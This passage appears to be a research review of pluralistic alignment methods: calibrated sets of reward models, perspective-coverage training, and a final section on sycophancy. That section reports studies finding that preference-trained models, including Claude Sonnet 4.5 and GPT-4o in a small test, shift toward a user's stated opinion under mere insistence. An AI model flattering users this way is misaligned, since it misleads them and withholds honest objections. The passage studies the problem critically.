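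Halpern and colleagues instead learn a small set of reward functions without information about who the raters are. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of rewards that rank A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. For the 60–40 question, one reward with weight 0.6 would favour A and another with weight 0.4 would favour B. The developer trains a separate model on each reward and, for each request, picks one at random according to the weights. The proportions hold however large λ is, because each model is pushed hard toward its own answer, though variety within each view can still shrink.

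They build the set one reward at a time. The first is fit to the share of votes on each pair, and each later one is fit to the remaining error. On four datasets, two to four rewards were enough to get a lower error than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at about six. But that benchmark is easy to beat, because a single ranking has to predict 100% or 0% for every pair, whereas a single Bradley–Terry reward can predict 60% before training exaggerates it.

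The main experiments by Halpern and colleagues cover only the rewards. To see whether the rewards led to different outputs, they used each one to rank 100 candidate answers to a prompt, and the rankings differed. Each additional reward requires another training run, and a service would have to keep several models available. Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices, as the street example shows.

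Their method for removing extreme rewards could also remove those of small minorities. It treats a reward as an outlier if that reward disagrees with people much more often than the best single reward does, whether the view it represents is harmful or only unpopular. Suppose a consistent 5% of raters disagree with everyone else on every pair. A reward that represented them perfectly would disagree with the population 95% of the time, while the majority's would do so 5% of the time. Under most reasonable settings, the method would therefore remove the minority's reward from a well-calibrated set.

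Overton-style training keeps a single model and changes what counts as a good answer. Fu and colleagues reward an answer for covering more of the listed perspectives and for not repeating itself, with a small bonus for correct format. An early version let several sentences count toward the same perspective, so they now match sentences and perspectives one to one. Training this way raised the coverage score of Qwen2.5-3B from 16.6 to 46.7, and the small model beat a 20-billion-parameter one. Here, optimizing hard for the reward helps minority views, provided they are on the list.

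A response earns no coverage reward for a perspective missing from the list. A language model generated what Fu and colleagues call human perspectives, and people then reviewed them, so the list may lack views that the generator rarely produced. The reward also counts each perspective equally, whether 2% or 70% of people hold it.

### Agreeing with whoever is asking

All of these methods test a model on neutral questions, but users often reveal their opinions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that revealing an opinion can undo pluralism in conversation. Models trained on human preferences tend to agree with the user because raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and training on a reward with the same bias strengthens this tendency.

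Suppose 60% of users support A, 40% support B, all of them say so, and the model agrees with each one. Its answers split 60–40, so it passes a test of distributional pluralism, but no user hears a reason to reconsider. The same model might also pass a test of Overton pluralism by setting out both sides when an evaluator asks without stating a view. Steerable pluralism is harder to distinguish from flattery because it requires the model to take up the user's perspective. The difference is whether the user asked for that perspective or only mentioned holding it.

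Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of any view they express, to point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and to change position only for a reason. To score the last of these, they separate revisions prompted by a new argument or fact from those prompted by insistence. In a small test on contested questions, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models shifted toward the user's position and scored poorly on the quality of their revisions.

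Testing two models on a few hundred cases is enough to show that the problem occurs, but gives little evidence of how common it is in newer systems. The score also depends on a judge deciding which reasons are good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that people with different values would decide differently. An evaluator could avoid much of that difficulty by asking each contested question three times, once neutrally, once as a supporter of A and once as a supporter of B, and counting how many of the perspectives in the neutral answer also appear in the other two.
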